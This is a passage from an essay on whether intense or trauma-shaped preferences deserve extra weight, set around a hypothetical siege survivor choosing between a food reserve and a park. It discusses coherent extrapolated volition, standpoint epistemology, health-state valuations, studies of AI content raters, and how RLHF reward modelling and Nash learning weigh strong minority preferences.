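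Three quantities describe how far the AI can rely on the result. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. If Ana could recover in several ways, some leaving her in favour of the reserve and others in favour of the park, her volition has a large spread. Muddle is how much the volition contradicts itself. Yudkowsky's example is somebody who wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Ana's volition would be muddled if she would hate having no reserve but would also hate seeing one because it reminded her of the siege. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

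The AI then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement between people's volitions without strong opposition. Coherence increases when more people agree, and when they hold their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Yudkowsky writes that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one of 60%. He gives no formula, but if we simply added up strengths, each member of the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as each member of the 60%. By this standard, Ana's intensity counts in her favour, and a calm resident with firm principles could have as much influence as a frightened one.

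But the AI also considers who people wish they were. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he actually hates Steve and made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, however intensely Fred wants it now.

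These two ideas are compatible if the AI applies them in order. Coherence is agreement between volitions, so on this reading the AI would first work out what Fred or Ana would want on reflection. It would count emotional strength only afterwards, so desperation alone would give no one extra influence. Felix's wish to bar the grandchildren would not count if he hoped one day to stop hating them. Ana's wish would lose the strength that came from a fear she hoped to overcome, but keep the strength that came from feelings she was content to have.

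Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific future. Spread, muddle and distance should weaken a positive demand faster than an objection. For example, our distant future selves might value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. That would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it might justify stopping anyone from destroying the supply. Ana's concern can be put as an objection or a positive demand. "Don't let anyone in the town starve" rules out a disaster, so it would need less support than the positive demand "build a store on this site instead of a park".

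Yudkowsky refused to build in a preference for good emotions, for example by extrapolating compassion but not hatred, even though doing so might seem safer. The judgement that compassion is better comes from human minds, so a procedure that includes our wish to be better people should already take it into account. The programmers also have no special authority to choose on everyone's behalf. By the same reasoning, designers shouldn't decide in advance that a survivor's fear is a distortion and their courage is not. That should depend on what the survivors themselves would want to keep. The outcome might be terrible, however. Yudkowsky conceded that if only 20% of people turned out to care about being nice, the rest might outvote them, and he considered giving a "Last Judge" the power to switch the AI off.

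The line about 10% and 60% is not a fixed rule of CEV. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky distinguishes the starting procedure, which is meant to find out what procedure humanity would want, from auxiliary rules meant to make the world pleasant to live in. He moves the rules about coherence and influence to the second group because too much compromise at the start could make it hard to replace the programmers' first attempt. They could still appear in the starting procedure if they avoided this problem. So whether strong emotions get extra influence would largely depend on humanity's volition. The wish to be a better person remains part of how Yudkowsky defines volition.

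Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, still allows a few people with a strong idealised preference to outweigh many with a weak one. In its example, a small number of committed vegans might be enough to protect animals, since few other people would gain much from harming them. It compares this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliament, in which each delegate has limited influence but can use much of it on one issue. Like an equal budget of votes, such a parliament would help Ana after reallocation but not after amplification.

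A note added in 2023 reports a serious flaw in that parliament, which Thomas Cederborg pointed out. If negotiations fail, a random participant becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would create heaven. An ordinary person's expected result from a failed negotiation is then

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

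This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the other 99% have reason to hand over all their resources in return for not being harmed. The hostile minority's power comes from the damage it can do. A system meant to protect people with strong feelings can therefore reward the most dangerous feelings, unless idealisation has already removed them.

Arbital recommends that the AI leave a matter alone where people's volitions don't agree. The AI should stop humanity from being destroyed but not interfere with anyone's pizza toppings. The choice between a reserve and a park probably falls in between, and an AI following CEV might prevent famine and leave the rest to the residents.

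### When values become symptoms

Trauma can distort people's beliefs about danger, which is a good reason to allow for correction. The psychologists Anke Ehlers and David Clark proposed in 2000 that post-traumatic stress disorder persists when people process what happened in a way that makes the threat seem current. Someone who survived a siege and feels it could resume tomorrow will want more protection than they need, and may give up things they would enjoy to get it. Many survivors know this about themselves and look for treatment. A planner that treated their fear as their true self would be ignoring what they say they want.

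But a desire isn't defective just because something terrible caused it. Heathwood makes this point about desires that advertising arouses. If the buyer is still glad to have the product when it arrives, getting it was good for them, even if the advertising was objectionable. The siege was far worse than any advertisement, but the same reasoning applies. Ana may have learned from it about something that had always mattered and that her neighbours have never had to notice, so her preference may be more accurate than theirs, which may reflect complacency.

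Ana starved as a child, so she also never had ordinary adult views about food that recovery could restore. The planner could try to imagine the woman she would have become without the siege, but that woman would differ from Ana in many ways, and it is not obvious why her wishes should replace Ana's. By the same standard, a nurse who chose her career because her mother died young would have to give it up as a distortion. It is more reasonable to ask what Ana would want if she recovered from her present state, because she would keep her memories and whatever she has learned from them.

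Describing desires as healthy or unhealthy can obscure whether they are rational. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper argues that Brandt's procedure distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but does not show which desires are rational. A desire can be unhealthy because it makes someone anxious and still be a wise response to the world. Jean Améry encountered this confusion in a book on the psychological effects of persecution, which described survivors like him as warped. He replied in *At the Mind's Limits* that his warped condition was morally superior to healthy straightness. Anyone who tried to cure his resentment would have been taking a side on what the perpetrators deserved.

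People have also used such labels to serve their own interests. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in the American South, claimed that enslaved people who ran away were suffering from a disease. Nobody in Ana's town is that cruel, but Chloe wants her park, and it would help her if a doctor explained Ana's vote as a symptom. Once people accept that explanation, Ana can't easily rebut it, because arguing passionately may make her seem more disturbed.

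Yudkowsky thought people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", they should accept his answer, because people are bad at predicting each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for each other's own good. He thought different precautions might apply to a superintelligence. The town's planner can't read minds, and its designers are residents with opinions about parks, so it should follow the rule for friends. It could tell Ana facts and ask her questions, much as Khader recommends for people who have come to want less because of deprivation, but it shouldn't replace her answer with a prediction.

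### Questions for Ana

The planner could start by asking whether Ana's preference rests on a false belief. Suppose the reserve would be worth 40 units to each resident in a shortage, and Ana thinks the chance of one is 20%. The reserve is then worth 8 to her. She values the park at 1, so she prefers the reserve by 7. If the real chance is 5%, the reserve is worth only 2 to her, and she prefers it by 1. Ben and Chloe each prefer the park by 2, so the park now wins by 4 to 1.

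But the planner has corrected only Ana's mistake. Suppose Ben and Chloe prefer the park because they assume a shortage could never happen. At the true chance of 5%, the reserve is also worth 2 to each of them, which cancels their preference for the park. Ana still prefers the reserve, so the town builds it.

| Whose beliefs the planner corrects | Ana | Ben and Chloe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Reserve by 7 | Park by 2 each | Reserve wins, 7 to 4 |
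| Only Ana's | Reserve by 1 | Park by 2 each | Park wins, 4 to 1 |
| Everyone's | Reserve by 1 | Indifferent | Reserve wins |

Comfortable lives can produce false beliefs too, so a town that examines only its survivors' preferences will be biased against them. False beliefs that come from comfort are easier to overlook because nobody treats Ben's lack of worry as a problem.

If Ana already knows the chance is 5%, telling her again will change nothing. Perhaps 2 of her 8 units come from the protection itself and the other 6 from being able to sleep. The planner could then ask whether she stands by the desire after thinking about where it came from. She might say yes, because the siege taught her how quickly a town can run out of food. Or she might say that the fear is no guide to anything and she is tired of it.

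It could also ask whether she would choose to lose the desire if she could do so painlessly and keep her memories. People may answer this differently from the question about endorsement. Ana might agree that her fear is excessive but refuse to give it up, because feeling safe would seem like a betrayal of a brother who starved. Or she might still believe food security is important but gladly give up the dread that comes with that belief. The planner could then treat the belief as her value and the dread as something she needs help with.

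If Ana would give up the dread, an idealised Ana would prefer the reserve by only 1. But the actual Ana still can't sleep, and a planner that ignored the other 6 units would be ignoring real suffering because it might one day end. Dworkin thought that people could be owed compensation for cravings they wished they didn't have, so disowning a desire can strengthen a claim to help. The best response depends on how long the fear is likely to last. If treatment would probably work within a year, the town should pay for it, stock Ana's cellar in the meantime, and base its plans for a thirty-year building on what she would want after treatment. If she has tried every treatment and none has helped, the planner should count the relief for as long as she needs it, provided the reserve would bring it.

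Suppose instead that Ana has no false beliefs, endorses the desire and would refuse to lose it. This is good evidence that the preference is hers, and the planner should stop treating it as a possible symptom. But it doesn't show that she deserves a larger say than anyone else with an equally strong and considered preference. Felix might also know all the facts, endorse his hatred and refuse to lose it, and his wish to bar the grandchildren would still be unacceptable.

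The answers can also mislead. A survivor may disown a reasonable fear because her family has mocked her for it. Dora may sincerely endorse wanting very little. Ana may guess how the planner will use her answers, and if admitting to dread could reduce her influence over the reserve, she has a reason to describe that dread as a principle. If the town discounted the wishes of anyone with a diagnosis, survivors would have a reason to avoid the doctors who could help them.

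## Does having suffered make someone a better judge?

If Ana knows the facts, endorses her wish and would refuse to lose it, the wish is hers, but she could still be wrong about how much a food reserve matters. She could also be right where her neighbours are wrong, because she has starved and they haven't. In that case the planner has a reason to listen to her as a witness, regardless of how badly she wants the reserve or how hard her life has been.

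Some of what she knows is easy to pass on. She may remember which supplies ran out first, and Ben could read that in a history of the siege. He would find it much harder to learn what weeks of hunger feel like.

### What standpoint theorists claim

Philosophers have developed this idea furthest in standpoint theory, which concerns what oppressed people know about their oppression. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, trace the theory to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who thought workers were better placed than factory owners to see how the owners exploited them. From the 1970s, feminist scholars such as Dorothy Smith and Nancy Hartsock made a similar argument about women. Ana's neighbours don't oppress her, so the theory applies to her only by analogy.

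Standpoint theorists usually hold that social position shapes what people know, and that a marginal position can bring some advantages in knowledge. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, distinguishes these advantages from a standpoint, which people have to achieve. For example, somebody with a physical disability has an advantage in redesigning a city block, because they have more evidence about its obstacles and may have learned to notice them. To achieve a standpoint, people have to examine how power shapes what they and others believe. Toole compares this to the training that makes someone an expert, and thinks people who have never been marginalised can achieve a standpoint too.

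Ana learned about hunger by living through the siege, but she didn't necessarily learn why the town starved. A historian who has interviewed fifty survivors and read the council's grain accounts may understand the causes better than she does.

Liam Kofi Bright objects to requiring that a standpoint be achieved. According to Milanovich's *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (2025), Bright worries that educated people will decide in advance what counts as understanding and then ignore members of the group who disagree. Bright would define a group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority vote among those affected. Milanovich replies that this abandons the theory's original purpose of criticising how society shapes people's beliefs, including those of the oppressed.

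Each side identifies a real danger. A planner who listens only to survivors who have "reflected properly" can pick the ones who agree with him. But if most survivors came out of the siege like Dora, expecting little from life, a majority vote among them would reproduce those low expectations.

### Táíwò's case against deference

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic ideas of standpoint theory but rejects a common way of applying them. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he describes a call with Helen, a journalist who offered to hand over a story to him because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated community Helen had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

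His main argument is about selection. The people most affected by an injustice are often in prison, out of work or offline, so they rarely get into the rooms where others make decisions. Those who do get in tend to differ from the rest of their group in the ways that got them there. Deferring to them can therefore give more influence to a group's most advantaged members while seeming to help its least advantaged.

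The same selection would affect the town's consultation. The people who starved worst in the siege are dead. Some of the others are too ill or ashamed to attend, and a survivor who speaks confidently at a public meeting may come from a family that had a hidden sack of flour. The planner could learn a lot from that survivor and still get a misleading picture of the siege.

Táíwò also doubts that trauma teaches people much, and calls pain "a poor teacher". He concedes that suffering can build understanding, especially when people work through it together, but he would bet that it destroys more often than it builds. He presents this part of the essay more as a conviction than as an argument. The field studies of war and disaster don't answer the question either, because they measured survivors' attitudes and choices, not whether their judgements were correct.

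As an alternative to deference, he describes what happened in Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. Within a month residents were reporting that their water was discoloured and smelled alarming, while the state's environmental department insisted that it was safe. The residents could tell that something was wrong, but they needed laboratory tests to prove what it was. They recruited scientists and gave their neighbours sampling kits, and the tests showed that the water contained lead. Similarly, if Ana warned that the town's grain was running low, the planner should measure it.

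Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, defend a narrower kind of deference. They imagine a non-binary person telling a restaurant owner that an all-gender toilet sign showing a mermaid or an alien is harmful. They argue that the owner should normally believe this, because members of a marginalised group know more than outsiders about their own experience of marginalisation. Even an owner who isn't convinced may have a duty to take the sign down. Other considerations can override both the duty to believe and the duty to act. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that philosophers should also defer in such cases, although their work requires a critical attitude.

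This version avoids part of Táíwò's objection, since Helen was deferring to him about an experience that neither of them had had. It also fits Emil's case, because he can tell the town how the besiegers' tune affects him. But taking down a sign is a small burden, whereas Ana's neighbours would have to give up their park, so they can reasonably ask for more than her assurance.

Tilton and Toole agree with Táíwò and add that habitual deference makes people intellectually lazy. An owner who removes the sign without understanding the complaint won't recognise the next harmful sign. They recommend giving "special weight" to marginalised people's testimony on subjects where their marginalisation is relevant, and treating a surprising claim as a reason to inquire further. On this approach, Ben should ask Ana why she thinks the town is unprepared and take her answer seriously even if it contradicts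 what he believed. They don't say how to turn special weight into a number, which a planner that adds up preferences would need.

Listening may not be enough, however. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, argue that some knowledge of oppression is emotional at root, and that people who have not been oppressed can't acquire it. One of their examples is a woman who feels uneasy at a sexist "compliment" although she has learned that she ought to feel flattered. Through her unease, she recognises that something is wrong before she can say what. If hunger is similar, Ben will never fully know what Ana knows. That seems plausible for what starving feels like. But the planner has to compare the badness of hunger with other things, and remembering hunger vividly doesn't guarantee that someone will make that comparison well.

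### Patients and the public

Health researchers have useful evidence on this because they have asked both patients and healthy people to value the same conditions. In one common method, the time trade-off, people imagine living ten more years with a condition and say how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Someone who would give up two years values a year with the condition at 0.8 of a healthy year.

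Patients often give the higher figure, meaning they consider the condition less bad than healthy people do. This should surprise anyone who assumes that experience reveals how terrible a harm is. But in *How Bad Is Depression?* (2009), Pyne and colleagues reported that depressed patients rated depression as worse than the general public did.

Choosing between the patients' valuations and the public's has odd consequences for the patients. Suppose patients value a year with some condition at 0.8 and the public values it at 0.6.

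| Whose value the health service uses | Gain from curing the condition for a year | Gain from an extra year of life with it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The public's | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Using the patients' own rating of their condition weakens their claim to a cure and strengthens their claim to treatment that keeps them alive. So deferring to people about how bad their condition is doesn't always help them get what they want.

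Healthy people typically underestimate how well people adapt to illness and disability. Riis and colleagues (2005) gave dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to record their mood at random moments for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, but the healthy people had expected life on dialysis to be much more miserable. People can partly correct this mistake without falling ill. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) found that healthy people rated quality of life with paraplegia higher after thinking about how they had adapted to past upsetting events.

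Patients make mistakes too. The dialysis patients overestimated how happy they would have been if they had never been ill. Patients may also rate their lives highly because they have given up hoping for more, or because response shift has changed what the numbers mean to them, so a high rating alone doesn't show that a condition is bearable.

People with first-hand experience of a condition can disagree about how bad it is. Smith and colleagues (2006) studied current and former patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that diverts waste into a bag. Current patients valued life with a colostomy more highly than the public did, but former patients, whose surgeons had reversed the operation, gave values close to the public's. The former patients may have remembered life with a colostomy as worse than it was, or they may have had one too briefly to get used to it.

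Ana resembles a former patient when she talks about hunger, which she last experienced as a child, and a current patient when she talks about fear. Her report that she lies awake at night is probably more reliable than her memory of how hunger felt fifty years ago. If fear is like depression, which people seem to adapt to badly, her neighbours may be underestimating hers.

In England, NICE has patients describe their health on a questionnaire and has members of the public, who pay for the service and may need it one day, say how bad each state of health would be. In its 2003 guidelines, Sweden's Pharmaceutical Benefits Board instead preferred the values of people living with the condition. Each group makes its own mistakes, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which to ask. The town could follow NICE by having survivors describe what hunger and fear did to them, then having all the residents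 decide how much they would give up to prevent it. The survivors would need to include how people recovered, or Ben would probably make the usual mistake of healthy people.

### People who rate content for AI systems

AI developers face a similar choice when they recruit people to judge whether content is harmful. They use the ratings to train content filters, and they turn them into a reward for training language models. Several research teams have tested whether raters with relevant bad experiences judge content differently.

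In the largest of these studies, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. After controlling for other characteristics, they found that the 29% who said they had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. If someone who had never been a target would flag 20% of comments, an otherwise similar person who had been a target would flag about 27%.

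But people who had seen others targeted had only 0.78 times the odds of those who hadn't. In this model the two effects multiply, so a person with both experiences has odds only about 16% higher than a person with neither. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets may sympathise with other victims, while witnesses may compare new comments with worse ones they have seen. The data can't confirm either explanation. The researchers also asked about these experiences after the rating task, so the comments may have influenced the answers. Being a target made less difference than religion. Raters who called religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant.

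*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected more judgements from each person, asking 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. The study oversampled borderline requests, such as one asking which objects academic papers most often mention in connection with self-harm. Experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media were the two strongest predictors of higher ratings. Yet all the measured traits together, including age, education, politics and moral outlook, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained about 27%.

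Li and colleagues point out that the traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests, not between people. Even so, a planner that knew a rater had suffered online abuse would learn very little about how that rater would judge a particular request. The ranking of traits is also less certain than it looks, because the 15,000 ratings came from only 100 people and the analysis did not account for some people giving higher ratings than others for reasons unrelated to those traits.

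*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, October 2026) tested the effect of having an experience separately from the effect of thinking about it. The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of them because they had a relevant background, such as being a migrant for posts about immigration. Each person rated ten ambiguous posts on a five-point scale of harm. Before rating, 60 of them read a short story about a local controversy and discussed its themes with an AI interviewer, which summarised what each person had said in a first-person account that they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

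Recruiting people for relevant experience made no detectable difference to the harm ratings, but leading them to reflect did. Those who reflected gave an average rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for those who did not. The difference was larger among people recruited without the relevant background (0.40, compared with 0.28), who often drew on other parts of their lives, such as class or where they grew up. With 52 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of background like the one Kumar and colleagues found.

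Reflection also lowered agreement among the raters, from 0.11 to 0.07 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement would have been low anyway, because the researchers wrote the posts so that people with different backgrounds would read them differently. On posts about gender, the average rating barely changed, but the ratings became more spread out. Some raters used their own experience to explain why a post was less harmful than it seemed.

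Those who reflected may have given higher ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Munir and colleagues cite the fall in agreement as evidence against this, since a shared hint should have brought the ratings closer together. This evidence helps but isn't conclusive, because differences in how readily people take hints would also spread the ratings out. The researchers acknowledge that the interviewer's summary may also have influenced people. Their result resembles the finding from Afghanistan that living near an attack was linked to a difference in people's choices only when they had just recalled something frightening. If both results are right, Ana's answers would depend on whether the planner asked her about the siege first.

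None of these studies measured clinical trauma. Kumar and colleagues asked whether people had been targets of toxic content, which could mean one insult or years of threats. Li and colleagues relied on people's own reports of online toxicity. Munir and colleagues selected people by migration, religion, gender and sexual orientation, so a woman counted as having relevant experience of gender issues whether or not anyone had mistreated her.

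A higher rating is also not necessarily more accurate. A rater who has been harassed may recognise a veiled threat that others miss, or may see a threat where there is none, and either would raise the rating. Researchers could tell these apart only by checking the ratings against something else, such as whether the sender of a message went on to attack its target. Many questions about harm may have no such check. It can also be unclear whose harm a rating describes. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images separately for harm to themselves and harm to others, and the ratings for harm to others were consistently higher. A survivor is well placed to report harm to themselves, but rating harm to others means making a prediction about strangers.

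### Choosing the jury

If raters with different histories disagree, somebody has to decide whose judgement the AI system will follow. A developer who takes the majority label chooses whichever group has the most raters. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, proposes a way to make this choice explicit, using the data that Kumar and colleagues had collected.

Their method starts by training a model to predict how each rater would judge a new comment, based on the comment and the rater's past ratings and characteristics. The person in charge then specifies a jury, for example twelve seats, six of them for people who have been harassed. The system draws raters who fit the description and combines their predicted verdicts. It repeats this with many draws so that the result doesn't depend on who happens to be picked.

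Suppose a website has jurors rate comments from 0 to 4 and removes any comment that averages 2 or more. Jurors who have been harassed would give a particular comment 3, and everyone else would give it 1. If three of the twelve jurors have been harassed, the average is 1.5 and the comment stays, but if six have, the average is 2 and the website removes it. The moderator has to choose between these juries, but users can see the choice and object to it. When Gordon and colleagues let real moderators compose juries, the verdict changed for 14% of comments.

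Jury learning doesn't show which jury is right. It also chooses jurors by category, and categories predict individuals' judgements poorly. Munir and colleagues cite research in which people's own earlier judgements predicted their ratings far better than their demographics did. Li and colleagues also found that personal data improved predictions. When they gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's ratings for the other 50 were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead.

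Better predictions let a developer model a particular juror more accurately, but the developer still has to decide who is on the jury. Kumar and colleagues avoided that choice by adjusting a filter to each user, which made it much more accurate for individuals. This works when everyone can have their own filter, but Ana and Ben live in the same town and need a decision that applies to both of them.

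A moderator who reserves a seat for someone who has been harassed may also not get a rating informed by that experience. If Munir and colleagues are right, the juror's history may affect their rating only when something brings it to mind. Asking jurors to explain their verdicts would show whether they are drawing on relevant experience.

### How far a witness's weight extends

There is a standard answer to how much extra weight a better judge should get. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that when people vote independently on which of two answers is correct, the group is most likely to be right if each vote has the weight

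$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is that person's chance of being right. (This assumes that either answer is equally likely at the start and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.) Suppose the town asks whether its grain would last the winter. If Ana is right about such things 80% of the time, her vote has a weight of 1.39. If Ben and Chloe are right 60% of the time, theirs have 0.41 each, so she outvotes them. If she is right only 65% of the time, her weight is 0.62 and they outvote her.

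Ana's past affects her weight only by changing her chance of being right, which can differ from one question to the next. She may be right about rationing 80% of the time but about the chance of another siege only half the time, in which case her answer about the siege would get no weight. The formula also requires people to judge independently, so ten survivors who have been telling each other the same story for fifty years should together get a weight closer to that of one witness than of ten.

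When people simply want different things, there is no *p*. Ben isn't mistaken in liking parks, so Ana can't be a better judge of whether he does. But she can show him that he has misjudged how much he would lose in a shortage. Suppose everyone accepts that the chance of a shortage is 5% and values the park at 1.5 units. Ana says a shortage would cost each resident 40 units, while Ben and Chloe guess 20. The reserve is then worth 2 units to Ana and 1 to each of the others. The park wins because Ben and Chloe together prefer it by 1 unit, while Ana prefers the reserve by only 0.5. If the planner has good reason to accept Ana's estimate, the reserve is worth 2 units to each of them, and all three would be better off with it than with the park.

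Ana's knowledge changed the decision by correcting the estimates for Ben and Chloe, without giving her own welfare any extra weight. A multiplier on Ana's preferences would have left Ben and Chloe's mistake in place, and it would also have applied to decisions that have nothing to do with hunger.

Some philosophers would let knowledge affect political power more directly. Keeling (2025) introduces a progressive case for epistocracy, which gives more power to people who know more, and calls the result "standpoint epistocracy". In the town, a similar idea might give survivors extra votes on food policy. These would be easier to defend than extra votes on everything, but a vote on food policy also decides how much everyone must give up, and Ana is no expert on what Ben's park is worth to him. The town could instead guarantee survivors a hearing and require the planner to answer what they say,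 which would use their knowledge without reducing the weight of anyone else's vote.

A person's weight as a witness can also go down. If Ana turns out to be wrong about how long grain keeps, the planner should trust her less about grain. Her hunger and fear would still count for as much as anyone else's, and she would keep her vote on the town's principles.

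## What do current AI training methods do with strong preferences?

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually ask people only which of two answers they prefer, not how desperate they are, how hard their lives have been or what they know about the subject. If Ana were one of the raters, her past could influence the model only through her choices.

### How choices become scores

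Developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that a rater picks A is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

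A score gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being picked, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Fitting the scores reverses this calculation, so if raters pick A 73% of the time, the gap must be about 1. This is a reasonable way to measure the intensity of one person's preference, because the more strongly someone prefers A, the less often they will pick B.

The method runs into trouble when it pools people who disagree. Suppose one tenth of raters value A over B by 10 units, nine tenths value B over A by 0.5, and each person chooses as the formula predicts. Suppose also that a unit means the same for everyone, which is the kind of comparison Robbins thought no evidence could support. On average, A is better by

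$$0.1\times10-0.9\times0.5=0.55$$

But A's share of the choices is only

$$0.1\times0.99995+0.9\times0.378\approx0.44$$

A reward model that fits these choices scores B 0.24 higher than A, and training pushes the language model towards B. If the minority preferred A by 1,000 units instead of 10, A's average advantage would be almost 100 units, but A would still win only 44% of comparisons. The minority already picks A practically every time, so a stronger preference barely changes its choices.

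Intensity still counts for something, because raters in the majority have a weak preference and so choose inconsistently. A would need half the raters in a show of hands, but here it needs about 20%. If we added up utilities, it would need only about 5%. Even this small allowance for intensity can disappear if a system replaces raters' individual labels with a majority verdict before training, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do.

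The same thing happens in Ana's case. If she prefers the reserve by 7 while Ben and Chloe each prefer the park by 2, the reserve has the higher total utility but gets only 41% of the choices.

Training can then magnify a small gap in scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often, a gap of 0.24 might lead the trained model to give B 56% of the time. If the developers made the scores count ten times as much relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model would give B 92% of the time.

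The formula also implicitly compares the strength of different people's preferences. Ana's choices alone can't normally determine the scale of her utilities, so Bradley-Terry sets the scale by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If trauma amplified Ana's preference, she would choose more consistently, and the method would record a stronger preference. But it would also record a stronger preference for a careful rater than for a careless one who wanted the same thing just as much. If frightening memories make survivors' answers more erratic, as Vieider suspected in the Afghan data, the method would record their preferences as weaker.

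### What happens with more than two answers

With many possible answers, Bradley-Terry training resembles a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate, the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and complete freedom to set each answer's reward, the reward model ranks answers by Borda score. This is because the best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

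*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with colours that applies equally well to the town. Suppose two survivors rank the reserve first, the swimming pool second and the park last, while three other residents rank the park first, the reserve second and the pool last. If the planner compares only the reserve and the park, the park wins by three to two. If it adds the pool, each of the five residents compares each project with two others, which makes ten comparisons per project. The reserve wins seven of its ten, the park six and the pool two, so the reserve now wins overall.

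This helps the survivors because they rank the pool above the park, and it would help them just as much if they were nearly indifferent between the two. The result also depends on which alternatives are available. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that extra copies can change the scores of all the other answers. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

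Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. An answer that a few people desperately need and most people slightly dislike will usually get a low score.

### How much welfare training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a quantity called distortion to measure how much average utility a training method can lose. Distortion is the best average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 5 means the method could achieve only a fifth of the best possible average utility.

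Their model puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, so an amplified person can count for more than others, but only up to that cap. A number β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 5 when β is 10.

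The proof uses a population much like Ana's town. Suppose β is 10, and 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 91% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.02. Every answer, including the special one, then wins about half its comparisons. The special answer's average utility is 0.09, about five times that of any other answer, but nothing in the data identifies it. If there are many answers, any method will almost certainly pick a worse one.

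Standard training can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, its distortion is at least about twice the minimum when β is large, and at most the square of the minimum (25 when β is 10). With a limit on drifting, distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the example behind this result, a tiny minority gets too much influence. Suppose almost everyone values a popular answer at 1, a second-best answer at 0.1 and a niche answer at 0, while one person in 5,000 values only the niche answer, at 1. If raters nearly always compare the second-best and niche answers with the popular one, both lose almost every time. The niche answer loses slightly less often because its few supporters always choose it, so it gets a higher score than the second-best answer. If the original model hardly ever gives the popular answer and can't drift far enough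 to start giving it, training pushes the model towards the niche answer, which nearly everyone values at 0, instead of the second-best answer, which they value at 0.1.

This requires a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original model tends to give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) studies that mismatch when developers also cap the reward scores, and its subtitle calls standard training "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab, one of the coauthors, also worked on the original result.

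Gölz and colleagues find that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, even with a limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point. The method looks for a mix of answers that raters would prefer at least half the time to any rival mix, rather than giving each answer a score.

That guarantee would not help the minority in the 44% example. B wins 56% of the comparisons, so Nash learning would always choose B if drifting carried no penalty. On a scale from 0 to 1, B's average utility is 0.045 and A's is 0.1, so people would get less than half the welfare they could have had, which is still well within the guaranteed factor of 5. Nash learning would also take the reserve away from the two survivors in the pool example, because three of the five residents prefer the park to either alternative. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider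 this an advantage, since they want training to respect majorities.

### Asking each person one more question

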